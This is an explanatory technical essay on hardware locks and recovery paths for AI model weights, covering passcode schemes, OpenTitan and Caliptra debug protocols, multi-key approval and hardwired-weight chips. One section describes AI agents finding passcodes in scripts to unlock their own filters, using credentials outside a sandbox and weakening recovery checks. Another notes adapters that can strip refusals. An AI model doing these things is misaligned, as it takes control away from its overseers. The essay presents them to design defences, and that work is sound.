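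Graham thought the important finding was that the configuration could be read back, and he criticised Microsemi for not addressing it. He seems right, because a customer who relied on Actel's promise was exposed whether the function was a backdoor or a forgotten test feature, and only a new chip design could remove the function.

### One passcode or 10,000

The ProASIC3 key was so valuable because one secret opened every device. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 AI cameras with passcode-locked chips, and that extracting a passcode takes 32 hours, as it did on the ProASIC3. If the cameras share a passcode, an attacker needs one camera and 32 hours. If every camera has its own, the attacker needs

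10,000 × 32 = 320,000 hours,

which is more than 36 years on one workbench, or a little over four months on a hundred. They would also have to get hold of all 10,000 cameras, which is probably the greater obstacle.

Separate passcodes help with accidental leaks too. Suppose each camera has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of giving away its passcode, perhaps through a technician's notes or a discarded circuit board. With separate passcodes, the manufacturer can expect to lose one camera a year. With a shared passcode, the chance of at least one leak is

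1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%,

and one leak exposes the whole fleet.

| | Shared passcode | Separate passcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory time to open all 10,000 | 32 hours | 320,000 hours |
| Cameras the attacker must obtain | 1 | 10,000 |
| Cameras exposed by one leak | 10,000 | 1 |
| Average number newly exposed in the first year | About 6,300 | 1 |
| Cameras exposed if someone steals the manufacturer's records | 10,000 | 10,000 |

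Separate passcodes need more careful records, since losing one could leave a camera locked for good. A manufacturer can avoid keeping a list by computing each passcode from the camera's serial number and a master key. The whole fleet then depends on one secret, but the master key never has to be stored in a camera, so taking a camera apart doesn't reveal it.

Microsoft had a fleet-wide leak in 2016 involving Secure Boot, the start-up check on Windows devices. A signed settings file that could switch off the check on some devices got out, and anyone with a copy could use it. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Accidentally Leaks Key to Windows Backdoor* (2016) called it a leaked key. A reader objected that no key had leaked, though the practical effect was similar. The researchers quoted in BetaNews' *Microsoft creates Secure Boot backdoor, leaks golden keys* argued that Microsoft couldn't in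 practice revoke all the older start-up programs that accepted the file, because this would break installation discs, recovery partitions and backups.

### Stolen records and dishonest staff

The scenario in the last row of the table happened in 2011, when thieves broke into RSA, a security company that made small devices for generating login codes, and took the seed keys from which the devices computed their codes. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) consider this far more serious than the much more famous 2014 attack on Sony, because it undermined equipment that other organisations relied on for security. Giving each device a different seed key is little protection against a thief who has the manufacturer's copies.

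A list of 128-bit passcodes for 10,000 cameras would take up only 160 KB, so a limit on outgoing data that would slow the theft of a 70 GB model would barely slow the theft of the list. The MSI leak showed that companies can be just as careless with signing keys.

Employees can misuse a recovery path without breaking into anything. Abelson and colleagues report that between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including politicians, judges and journalists, and seem to have done it for money. A technician who can unlock AI servers could similarly copy a private model or loosen a competitor's filters, and the chip would treat both as authorised maintenance.

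An owner may not know that a path exists. Vodafone Greece hadn't bought the wiretapping functions for its telephone switches, but an upgrade in 2003 added them. Because Vodafone hadn't ordered them, it didn't have the auditing tools that went with them. Someone turned the functions on and tapped the phones of about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. Vodafone discovered this only when some text messages weren't delivered, and nobody has established who was responsible.

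The Greek telephone case applies quite directly to AI hardware. An operator that buys accelerators with an undocumented recovery function can't monitor when that function is used, and declining the feature when ordering may not remove it from the chip.

### Court orders

A company that can open a lock can also be forced to open it. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone could delete its data after too many wrong PIN guesses, and the FBI wanted Apple to sign a software update that turned this protection off. Trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes less than 14 minutes at one guess every 80 milliseconds.

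The FBI could have paid someone else to write the software, as Leif Ryge pointed out in an essay for Ars Technica, but only Apple could sign it. According to Techdirt's *Yes, The Backdoor That The FBI Is Requesting Can Work On Modern* (2016), Apple told reporters that it could also update the firmware on the separate security processor that held newer iPhones' keys, without erasing those keys. Some people had thought this processor would protect newer iPhones from such an order.

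The FBI withdrew its demand after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled how far such an order can go. An AI developer with a recovery key for machines in twenty countries could face similar demands to hand over decrypted weights or remove a filter that a government dislikes. If the developer has no key and can't change the code that enforces the lock, it can truthfully say that it can't comply. Ryge also noted that criminals could coerce the same employees.

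### Locking the owner out on purpose

Designers often limit the number of wrong guesses. Apple's Cloud Key Vault, which protects backups of users' passwords, permanently destroys the keys to a backup after ten wrong tries (Specter, 2016, *Apple's Cloud Key Vault, Exceptional Access, and False Equivalences*). Such a limit makes a short PIN much safer. It would also have hindered Skorobogatov and Woods, whose measurements depended on sending the chip a great many guesses.

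A limit on wrong passcodes lets an attacker disable recovery by using up the guesses. If 10,000 AI servers accept passcodes over a network and each locks permanently after ten errors, an attacker could disable recovery on all of them with 100,000 wrong passcodes, which would take 100 seconds at a thousand per second. If reaching the limit also erases the decryption key for the weights, the servers stop working at their next restart.

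There seems to be no well-documented case of anyone doing this to a fleet of chips. The risk is easy to reduce. A random 128-bit passcode is safe from guessing, so the chip doesn't need to destroy anything after ten errors. It could instead impose a delay long enough to make power measurements slow. It could also accept passcodes only through a physical port or a separate maintenance network.

A stolen passcode allows a worse version of this attack. If the chip lets its owner change the passcode, a thief can set a new one, lock the owner out, and demand a ransom, which a hospital might well pay to be able to update its model again.

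### When the locked model can find the passcode

An AI agent could also obtain the passcode during ordinary work. Suppose an agent runs on a server whose filter settings are protected by a lock register, and an administrator has put the passcode in a maintenance script so that updates can run overnight. An update fails, and someone asks the agent to find out why. The agent opens the script, as a competent technician would, and finds the passcode that unlocks its own restrictions.

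The agent might use a passcode stored in a script without any plan to escape. It may be trying to finish a task that the filter keeps blocking, or following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. In tests that Help Net Security described in November 2026, Anthropic's models sometimes used credentials of this sort, or files, from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, though the newest model did so much less often than an earlier one.

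An AI agent might look for the passcode that unlocks its own weights, so designers have to consider every place the passcode could appear, including logs, backups, chat messages and the agent's own record of earlier work. Giving each machine its own passcode limits the damage to one machine if the agent finds one, unless the agent can also reach the database that holds the others.

Moving the secret to another computer doesn't always help. If a signing service approves any request from the server's administrator account, an agent with access to that account can get new filter settings signed without seeing the private key, then send them to the chip. An agent that writes the recovery software could also introduce a flaw in the check, deliberately or by mistake, and a human reviewer might miss it.

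*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls for hardware controls that sit "below the model's reach". The paper is about slowing AI chips down when necessary, but the same principle applies to locking weights. Unlocking a model's safety configuration should require something the model can't obtain through software, such as a key on a card that a technician carries to the machine. This makes maintenance slower and more expensive, and some operators will be tempted to leave the card plugged in.

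### The argument over built-in access

Governments and security researchers have argued for decades about whether makers should give outside authorities a way to open their products. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip. Trusted agents would keep copies of its keys and give them to the police when the law allowed, but the plan failed. In 2014 and 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, again called for access to encrypted messages and devices.

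*Keys Under Doormats* was a response to those demands from fifteen computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had analysed similar plans in 1997. Abelson and colleagues made three main technical arguments. Built-in access would reverse good practice, such as deleting keys right after use so that a later theft reveals nothing about old messages. It would make systems more complex and therefore more prone to flaws. It would also concentrate valuable keys in a few places, where a thief could gain the same access as the police. The experts were especially concerned that, because the police wanted data quickly, keyholders would find it impractical to keep the keys offline or split them among several people.

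Jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to giving governments access. A company that gives one government access will find it hard to refuse the next, and somebody has to decide which governments deserve it.

The arguments about complexity and concentrated keys apply well to a lock on model weights. The argument about speed is much weaker here, because a developer may use its recovery key only a few times a year and can usually wait a day for it. Specter wrote on behalf of the same group in 2016 that repeated use greatly increases the chance that someone will steal, lose or misuse a key. If each use carries a 1 in 100,000 risk, a developer that uses its key twice a year for ten years runs a total risk of about 0.02%. A company that answers a hundred police requests a day over the same period uses its key 365,000 times and runs a total risk of about 97%.

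Matt Tait had argued that Apple's password vault showed companies could store very valuable keys safely. Specter replied that Apple had managed this by destroying its own keys, which left it with no access to protect. Tait answered on Lawfare that the group had refuted a subtly different claim from his. Specter's point seems more useful for a recovery path, because a destroyed key can't be used to reopen a lock.

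The dispute reached AI chips in 2025, when a Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). At the time, some people in the United States were proposing controls that could disable exported chips remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA rejected both the accusation and the proposals. It argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip as a warning.

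NVIDIA had commercial reasons to reassure buyers in China and elsewhere, but the security argument doesn't depend on its motives. A flaw in fixed circuitry is very hard to repair, as the ProASIC3 showed. Even *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip, acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states won't accept a switch that gives others so much leverage over them.

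NVIDIA's argument doesn't rule out every recovery path, though. NVIDIA objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but accepts optional software features that the user controls. A hospital that sets its own passcode on its machines would fit within that exception. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund used the same exception to defend software that verifies a chip's location, which it says would be neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. However, the Fund's quotation from NVIDIA leaves out the word "optional", which matters if a law makes the feature compulsory.

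### Makers can already sign new firmware

Critics of NVIDIA's position can reply that chip makers already have comparable power. A company that signs a chip's firmware can change what the chip does, including which operations it blocks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using this power on existing AI chips, arguing that firmware updates alone could make a chip such as the NVIDIA H100 disable its key functions when it detects tampering or an unauthorised border crossing.

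Ryge had argued in 2016 that almost every product with an update mechanism already had a "secure golden key", an idea people had ridiculed when The Washington Post suggested that Apple and Google invent one for the police. He counted nine signing keys on his own computer. An attacker who had any one of them and could intercept his updates could take complete control of the machine.

The reply is largely right about power, but in practice an operator can usually inspect a firmware update, test it on one machine and decline to install it, whereas a remote kill switch could act on every machine at once. Makers can also fix a flaw in firmware more easily than one in silicon. And Ryge didn't think the existing keys justified adding more. He wanted developers to require signatures from several people in different countries, so that no single theft or court order would be enough.

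*Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor* (Schneier on Security, 2018) argues that the difficulty lies in the technical and procedural systems around a backdoor rather than in the backdoor itself. Firmware signing also needs such systems, and manufacturers run them every day with mixed results.

How much risk a recovery path adds depends on where the chip checks the lock. If updatable firmware enforces the lock, whoever signs the firmware can already bypass it, so a well-guarded recovery key may add little risk. But signed firmware can't change a lock enforced by read-only code or fixed circuitry, so a recovery path may give attackers their first way to bypass the lock without a laboratory.

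## How can a chip allow recovery without giving away what it protects?

An attacker can do much less harm with a recovery path that restores a device to working order without its data. OpenTitan, an open security chip design, follows this principle when a faulty chip goes back to its maker. OpenTitan protects keys and firmware, so using its methods for model weights would mean adapting them.

### Choosing permanence one device at a time

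An OpenTitan chip records its stage of life in fuses. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines these stages for a chip that has left the factory:

| State | Processor | Debug access | Where the chip can go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROD | On | Closed | RMA or SCRAP |
| PROD_END | On | Closed | SCRAP only |
| RMA | On | Open | SCRAP only |
| SCRAP | Off | Closed | Nowhere |

RMA is short for "return material authorization", the electronics industry's term for sending a faulty part back. The maker can later reopen a PROD chip for repair, but a PROD_END chip stays closed even to someone with the right passcode. The two otherwise behave alike in use.

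The maker chooses between PROD and PROD_END as each chip leaves testing, so it can sell the same design in both forms. On OpenTitan the choice is final, because a PROD chip can't move to PROD_END later. Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips, borrows OpenTitan's life-cycle design, but its reference fuse map from CHIPS Alliance includes a passcode for moving from PROD to PROD_END. A maker could therefore ship repairable devices and permanently remove the repair option once they have proved reliable.

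With PROD_END, nobody has to guard a list of repair passcodes for years, but the maker also loses its best tool for finding out why chips fail. A mixture may be enough. Suppose a maker sells 10,000 chips and leaves 500 of them at PROD. If a fault later affects 1% of all the chips at random, the chance that none of the 500 has it is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%,

so the maker would almost certainly have a faulty chip that it could open.

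### Reopening a chip for repair

Each PROD chip has its own 128-bit passcode, which OpenTitan calls a token, and the maker reopens the chip by sending it that passcode. The maker keeps the passcodes, and the rest of the procedure limits what a thief or the maker itself can do with them.

Before the chip looks at the passcode, it burns one more step of an attempt counter in its fuses. If it recorded a wrong guess only after checking it, an attacker could cut the power after each failure and go on guessing forever. OpenTitan limits the total to 24, so the chance of guessing a random passcode is at most

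24 / 2^128 ≈ 7 × 10^−38.

The true chance is a little lower because ordinary state changes use the same counter. A new chip needs at least two state changes to reach PROD, which leaves an attacker at most 22 guesses.

Unlike Caliptra's version counters, this counter can use an error-correcting code. OpenTitan gives each step its own 16-bit word and chooses the word's two values so that moving from the first to the second only burns more bits, both in the word and in its check bits. This takes a lot of room, since 24 steps need 384 bits, not counting the check bits.

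Once the counter reaches 24, the chip stays in its current state. An attacker who used up the counter would make a PROD chip as permanent as a PROD_END chip, but it would keep working. The move to SCRAP is more worrying because it needs neither a passcode nor the owner's consent, and the chip accepts requests for it from software as well as from a debug port. Unless the firmware blocks access to the interface for these requests, an intruder could destroy the chip with one command.

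Next, the chip hashes the passcode and compares the result with a hash stored in its fuses. OpenTitan's *personalize.c*, a piece of factory software, writes only the hash into the chip and then locks that part of the fuses. Someone who read the fuses in a laboratory, as IOActive did on the RP2350, would still not have the passcode. Sending the stolen hash to the chip wouldn't work either, because the chip would hash it again.

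The thief could still use the hash to search for the passcode on their own computers, where the counter can't stop them. The passcode therefore has to be long, even though the chip allows only 24 tries. Those tries would have about a 6 × 10^−9 chance of finding a 32-bit passcode, but a search on the thief's computers, testing a billion values a second, would find it in about four seconds. The same search would be infeasible for a 128-bit passcode.

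The chip makes the comparison three times, so a single fault that skips one comparison isn't enough to get past the check. It also reads its life-cycle fuses three times at start-up, once in reverse order. If an attacker forces the fuses to read as all zeros, the chip enters its blank factory state, where nothing works without another passcode. On the RP2350, by contrast, the value that Cullen's fault substituted happened to enable debug access.

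Before the chip burns the RMA state into its fuses, hardware erases the flash memory. OpenTitan wipes the owner's area, the maker's area, an isolated area and all the ordinary data, and ignores any software setting that would protect them. The chip verifies the erasure before it changes state, so a thief who cuts the power halfway through is left with a partly erased chip that is still closed.

Finally, the chip's keys change. The hardware computes them from a root secret and the life-cycle state, using a one-way function:

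PROD key = F(root secret, PROD, ...)

RMA key = F(root secret, RMA, ...)

Open Se Cura lists the debug mode and a hash of the start-up code among the other inputs to the key. Someone who learns the RMA key can't work back to the PROD key. If a thief copied the owner's encrypted data before the wipe, the reopened chip can't decrypt it. Erased flash cells can keep faint traces of the encrypted data, but these are also useless without the PROD key.

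OpenTitan included this last step partly to protect customers from the maker, which holds the passcodes and could otherwise open a customer's chip and impersonate the customer. A chip in RMA can never return to PROD, so the maker also can't open a chip, tamper with it and put it back into service. The drawback is that the maker can use RMA to find a fault but can't give the customer back a repaired chip.

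### Recovering the device or recovering its secrets

A 70 GB model wouldn't fit in a security chip's flash, so OpenTitan's wipe wouldn't erase it. But the chip could hold the key that encrypts the drive. When the chip changed state, that key would disappear and the whole drive would become unreadable without anyone overwriting 70 GB. The developer could then load the weights onto a replacement machine from its own copy.

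Resetting the device works well if another copy of the weights exists. If a hospital has fine-tuned the weights on its own records, somebody has to make a backup in advance and keep a key that can decrypt it without the chip. That key also allows recovery, but it is more dangerous than a reset because it gives access to the weights themselves. The two kinds of recovery therefore deserve different protection. Technicians may need to reset devices every week, and a mistake there causes some downtime. Hardly anyone should need to decrypt the backup, so the hospital can keep its key offline.

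Erasure protects integrity less well than confidentiality, because a thief can load another model onto the erased device, as on ST's microcontrollers. Changing the keys helps, because the reopened chip can no longer sign attestations as the old device. A hospital's server that checks attestation would refuse to connect to it. But nobody would notice the switch on a camera that works offline, because no server checks it.

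### A fixed number of reopenings

OpenTitan also has a lock that can open several times, which it uses before a chip goes on sale. Chips travel from the factory that makes the silicon to another company that packages and tests them, and OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* trusts neither to keep the chip's secrets. The maker can therefore lock each chip for the journey and reopen it on arrival. The states form a chain, and every arrow burns more fuses:

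TEST_UNLOCKED0 → TEST_LOCKED0 → TEST_UNLOCKED1 → ... → TEST_LOCKED6 → TEST_UNLOCKED7

While the chip is locked, its processor can't run and debug access is closed. Reopening it requires a passcode, but locking it doesn't. After its first unlocking, a chip can be locked and reopened seven times, and nobody can add an eighth because the chain can't run backwards.

A maker that goes through the whole chain uses 15 of the 24 counter steps, including the one for the first unlocking, and one more to move to PROD. That leaves eight attempts for the chip's whole working life. Having fewer attempts hardly changes an attacker's chance of guessing the passcode, but it gives technicians less room for typing errors.

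OpenTitan uses one test passcode for all seven reopenings, so someone who sees it at the first factory could use it at every later stage. Caliptra's fuse map has seven separate test passcodes. The separate passcodes are well worth the extra 768 fuses, because a thief who steals the third can't use it for the fourth reopening.

A designer could adapt the chain to a deployed AI system by allowing, say, seven changes to a locked model over ten years. The chain would need to end in a locked state. An attacker with the passcode could still do damage the first time they opened the lock, or quickly use up all seven openings, so the passcode needs as much protection as it would for an unlimited lock.

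Its main advantage is that every opening leaves a permanent record. OpenTitan lets software read both the current state and the number of steps used. If an owner recorded 9 steps last year and reads 11 today, they know that someone has changed the state or tried to. The intruder can't lower the count, because burned fuses can't be restored.

### Temporary debug access

Engineers often want to inspect a running machine and then return it to service, but OpenTitan's standard design does not allow this on production chips. *Device Life Cycle* explains that temporary access would have to end after a set time and a set number of restarts, so the chip would need a protected timer and a permanent record of restarts. It would also need a challenge-response check. Even then, an outsider with debug access could take over the chip without its processor detecting it, which OpenTitan considered too dangerous.

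Caliptra does allow temporary access. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Before start-up, someone sets a pin that requests debug access. The hardware clears its working copies of the device's secrets before it opens any debug connection.
2. The engineer asks for a particular level of access.
3. The chip replies with its identifier and a fresh 384-bit random number.
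4. The engineer signs the reply with two private keys, one conventional and one quantum-resistant, and returns both signatures with the matching public keys.
5. The chip compares a digest of the public keys with the one fused for that level, then checks both signatures.
6. The chip opens that level of access.

The identifier stops anyone from using a reply meant for another machine. But if a maker fuses the same key digests into every chip, anyone who steals the private keys can sign a new reply for any of those chips. OpenTitan's repair passcodes don't have this weakness, because each one works on only one chip.

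Caliptra has eight levels by default, each with its own fused digest. The lowest opens Caliptra itself, and the designer of the surrounding chip decides what the others open. *Secure Debug VLSI SoC Paper* proposes a similar scheme with certificates and notes that test engineers, repair staff and security analysts need different access. On an AI accelerator, a repair shop might get a level that lets it test the cooling and power circuits but not read the memory that holds the weights.

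The procedure doesn't change the life-cycle state, so the access should end when the chip restarts. Caliptra also allows the procedure in PROD_END, a state in which OpenTitan's standard design provides no access, so a buyer can't assume that a Caliptra-based chip in PROD_END is sealed. To seal it, a maker would presumably also have to leave the eight key slots empty and lock them.

Clearing Caliptra's own secrets doesn't necessarily protect the weights. If someone has set the pin, later firmware can run the same exchange after start-up, when a decrypted model may already be in memory. Caliptra signals to the rest of the chip that debug access is opening, but the chip's designer has to build the circuit that clears the weights. It would be safer still for the service that holds the decryption key to withhold it from any machine started with the pin set.

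OpenTitan has since allowed temporary access in a version of its design that sits inside larger chips. In OpenTitan's *SoC Debug Control (soc_dbg_ctrl)*, the debugger must request access early in start-up, before the chip finishes computing its root keys. The chip uses the request as an input to those keys, so a debugging session runs with different keys from an ordinary one. If the debugger doesn't prove its authority in time, it has to wait for the next restart.

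This makes secrets much safer during temporary access. It doesn't address OpenTitan's original concern about hijacking, because an engineer who controls the processor could still alter a filter or the model in memory. An operator should take the machine out of service before allowing access, then restart it and recheck the weights afterwards.

### Changing settings without opening the chip

Most corrections don't need debug access. A hospital replacing a faulty model, for example, only needs the chip to accept a new signed file. A draft OpenTitan protocol lets an owner change a chip's configuration, or pass the chip to a new owner, without going through RMA.

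The owner opens the configuration for a change with an unlock key, signs the new version with an owner key, and makes it final with an activation key. The unlock and activation commands include a random number that the chip replaces after each successful command. After unlocking and before activation, the chip tries the new configuration with new firmware in a spare half of its flash. If it finds no valid firmware there, it starts the old version, so a bad update needn't disable the device.

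The unlock key signs no configuration, but in the most permissive mode, a thief who has only that key can open the chip to any new owner and then install their own keys. OpenTitan therefore lets the owner restrict it. In one mode, the unlock key can only start a change by the same owner. In another, it can't unlock anything, and the chip accepts a new configuration only if the owner key has signed it and its version number is higher than the current one. That last mode would suit a locked AI model well, though security would then depend entirely on the owner key.

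Handing a chip to a new owner carries a different risk, because the current owner has to remember to wipe any secrets. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the owner does this before signing the request to unlock, whereas in the RMA procedure, the hardware wipes them. A company selling used AI servers could easily forget this step.

### Approval by several key holders

OpenTitan suggests keeping the owner key offline in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing its keys, and requiring several people to approve each use. Suppose any three of five key holders can approve a recovery. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder's key, independently, the chance of compromising at least three is

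10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose three and four holders out of five. Recovery fails if at least three holders lose their keys. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, again independently, the chance is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

Changing the number of approvals trades one risk against the other:

| Approvals needed | Chance of abuse | Chance that recovery fails |
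|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys makes both abuse and lockout far less likely than relying on a single key. Requiring all five nearly rules out abuse but makes it quite likely that the owner will one day be locked out.

These figures assume that the five keys fail independently, and in practice they often won't. The holders may work in the same building, answer to the same court or use the same model of smart card. Add a 1% chance of some event that compromises all five keys at once, and the chance of abuse rises to

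0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%,

more than nine times the original figure. A fire that destroys several keys would do the same to the chance of losing access.

A single attack can also fool all the key holders at once. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The thieves had altered the web page where the approvers checked the transaction, so each approved a transfer that looked normal. Holders of a recovery key for an AI system should check the digest of the new weights or settings on separate machines, using software from different suppliers if they can.

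It also matters where the rule is enforced. One method, secret sharing, splits a single key into pieces. To require three of five, the owner hides the key *s* in a random quadratic,

f(x) = s + ax + bx²,

and gives each holder one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and so reveal *s*, while two leave every value of *s* equally possible. (Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime.) But somebody has to put the key back together to use it, and an attacker who controls that computer gets the whole key.

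A security module that counts approvals avoids reassembling the key, but the chip still receives only one signature, so anyone who extracts the key from the module can sign without the approvals. The strongest arrangement is for the chip itself to check three separate signatures. It could do this with one fused 384-bit digest of a list of five public keys, but this would require more code in the part of the chip that is hardest to repair.

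OpenTitan's design for larger chips already does something like this with two parties. An owner can require a debugger to get the owner's approval before the vendor's approval opens the deepest level of access. On the same assumptions as before, requiring both keys cuts the chance of abuse to 0.25% but raises the chance that at least one key is missing to 19%. That risk is acceptable for debugging, which the owner can do without, but requiring both keys would be a poor rule for correcting a dangerous model.

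### Delay, physical presence and public logs

A delay gives the owner time to notice a theft. When an iPhone with Apple's Stolen Device Protection is away from familiar places, anyone changing its passcode has to pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass another. OpenTitan forces a restart after every attempt to change state, but a restart takes only moments. A useful delay for an AI server might be a day, with a warning sent to the owner and a way to cancel.

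Delays are harder to build into a chip than into a phone, because the chip needs a clock that an attacker can't move forward and may have no power between uses. The simplest solution is to count only the time the chip is switched on. A delay also holds up urgent repairs, such as replacing a model that gives unsafe doses. The chip could apply stricter settings immediately and delay looser ones, which is easy for a filter threshold. But it can't check whether new weights are safer than the old ones, so replacing the model would always have to wait, or need more approvals to skip the delay.

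Requiring someone to be physically present stops remote intruders, including an AI agent running on the machine. Caliptra ignores a request to enter RMA or SCRAP unless a pin on the chip is set, even if the request comes with the right passcode. This prevents software from scrapping a chip by itself, which might be possible in OpenTitan. Like a flash chip's write-protect pin, though, the pin doesn't help if the board lets software set it, for instance through the server's management controller.

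Requiring physical presence also takes a lot of labor. Visiting 10,000 servers at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, so the requirement suits rare operations much better than monthly updates.

Public logs make secret use of a recovery key much harder. A system called Certificate Transparency already uses such logs for website certificates. Companies that issue certificates submit them to the logs, and browsers such as Chrome reject a certificate that doesn't carry signed promises from log operators to include it. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

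A chip could similarly stay locked unless the request came with proof that it was in a public log. These logs arrange their entries in a tree of digests, so the chip could check one entry in a log of a million with about 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The chip would also need the log's public key. A dishonest log operator could show the chip an entry hidden from everyone else, but independent witnesses can make this harder by signing the log's current state, so that the chip and the public get the same version.

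A log doesn't block anything by itself, and somebody has to read it. It is much more useful with a delay, because if the chip waits a day after a request appears in the log, the owner can see the request and cancel it before the chip unlocks.

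## Which of these locks do AI chips have today?

A few AI chips already lock weights, though mostly not by burning them into fuses or guarding them with a passcode. Designs range from chips with a single model built into the circuitry at the factory to proposed chips that would enforce rules an owner or a group of states could rewrite.

| Design | Status | What it takes to change the model or the rules |
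|---|---|---|
| Weights built into circuitry | One product, plus designs on paper | A new chip |
| Accelerator that needs a secret key | Method tested in software | A new model file prepared for the same key |
| Encrypted weights for attested chips | Products, plus a standard in preview | A new encrypted file and a new release policy |
| Chip that enforces usage rules | Proposals | A new signed rule or authorisation |

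### Weights built into circuitry

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, launched a chip called the HC1 in February 2026. It runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in mid-2024, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The weights sit in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory sets in the pattern of the chip's layers, according to aicentral's *Hardwired*. Burning billions of weights into fuses isn't practical. Mask ROM avoids the problem because the factory prints all the bits at once, and the chip needs no circuit to program them later.

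The HC1 is very fast because, unlike a GPU, it doesn't have to keep fetching weights from separate memory. Taalas claims more than 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each user, and Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* reports measured speeds of 14,357 to 16,960. The chip draws about 200 watts. Comparisons with NVIDIA's GPUs are less useful, because they depend on the GPU and the settings. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) says the HC1 is about 48 times faster, aicentral says 74 times, and Financial Express says roughly a hundred times. Three weeks after the launch, aicentral noted that nobody had published independent tests.

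The speed comes with somewhat worse answers, because this first generation compresses the weights into a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, according to heise online.

A customer who wants a different model has to buy different chips. Taalas says it can turn a new model into silicon in about two months, because it changes only two of the chip's metal layers. Although that is quick for a chip, it is slow for a hospital whose model is giving unsafe doses. Each update would also mean replacing every chip the model runs on, and large models need many. The HC1 measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip a factory can print in one piece, so at the same density a model of 70 billion weights would need nine chips and a model of a trillion weights would need 125.

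AMD evidently thinks some customers will accept this. On 6 August 2026, it announced that it would buy Taalas (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026). In October, Nexithon Technologies wrote that the companies expected to close the deal in the fourth quarter, pending regulatory approval.

### Why fixed weights don't fix behaviour

A remote attacker who could rewrite a server's memory, as in the Eclypsium demonstration, still couldn't change weights stored in mask ROM, and the chip has no passcode to steal. But the HC1 also has ordinary rewritable memory, which holds the text the model is working on and any adapters. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) quotes Taalas describing adapter support as a way to keep some flexibility.

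The type of adapter it supports, called LoRA, adds a small correction to what a layer of the model computes. If the layer multiplies its input *x* by a fixed table of weights *W*, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner tables, *A* and *B*:

y = Wx + B(Ax).

The result is the same as if someone had changed the weights from *W* to *W + BA*. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typical table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. An adapter 16 numbers thick needs only

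2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072

numbers, less than 1% as many, to influence every output of that layer. Training an adapter is a form of further training, and further training can undo a model's refusals. An intruder who can load an adapter may therefore be able to remove the model's safeguards while every weight in the mask ROM stays as the factory made it.

Loading an adapter is also the only quick way to repair the model. A hospital could load one that corrects the doses while it waits for new chips. A designer who wants the repair without the risk could add a small, updatable lock on top of the permanent one. The card would then accept only adapters that the developer has signed, and use a version counter to reject old ones.

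Behaviour also depends on software that runs on the host computer and is not stored in the mask ROM. This software supplies the standing instructions that precede each user's question, chooses among the words the model rates as likely, and runs any filters.

### The Immutable Tensor Architecture

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes a cheaper and slower version of the same idea for laptops and other small devices. Each weight becomes a fixed arrangement of wires and adders. For example, a circuit can multiply by 0.375 by adding a quarter of the input to an eighth of it, and in binary both fractions need only shifted wires. The design uses an older and cheaper manufacturing process than Taalas does.

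Li hasn't built the chip, and the figures rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Quantity | Advantage over conventional hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Circuitry per multiplication | 4.85 times less | Simulation of an ideal layout |
| Circuitry per multiplication | 1.81 times less | Measurement of one 64-input neuron on an FPGA |
| Circuitry per multiplication | 1.62 times less | Estimate that allows for extra wiring |
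| Energy per operation | About 50 times less | Calculation for the chip alone |
| Power for the whole system | 10 to 15 times less | Estimate that includes the host computer |

The single-neuron measurement is the only one made on hardware. Li also tried to put a small network with 16,384 weights onto the same FPGA, but the hardwired version needed more than three times the logic the chip had. That was 15 times as much as the conventional version needed, presumably because the conventional version can reuse the same multipliers for many weights. Li reasonably concludes that the design needs a custom chip, but nobody has run a whole hardwired network of this kind.

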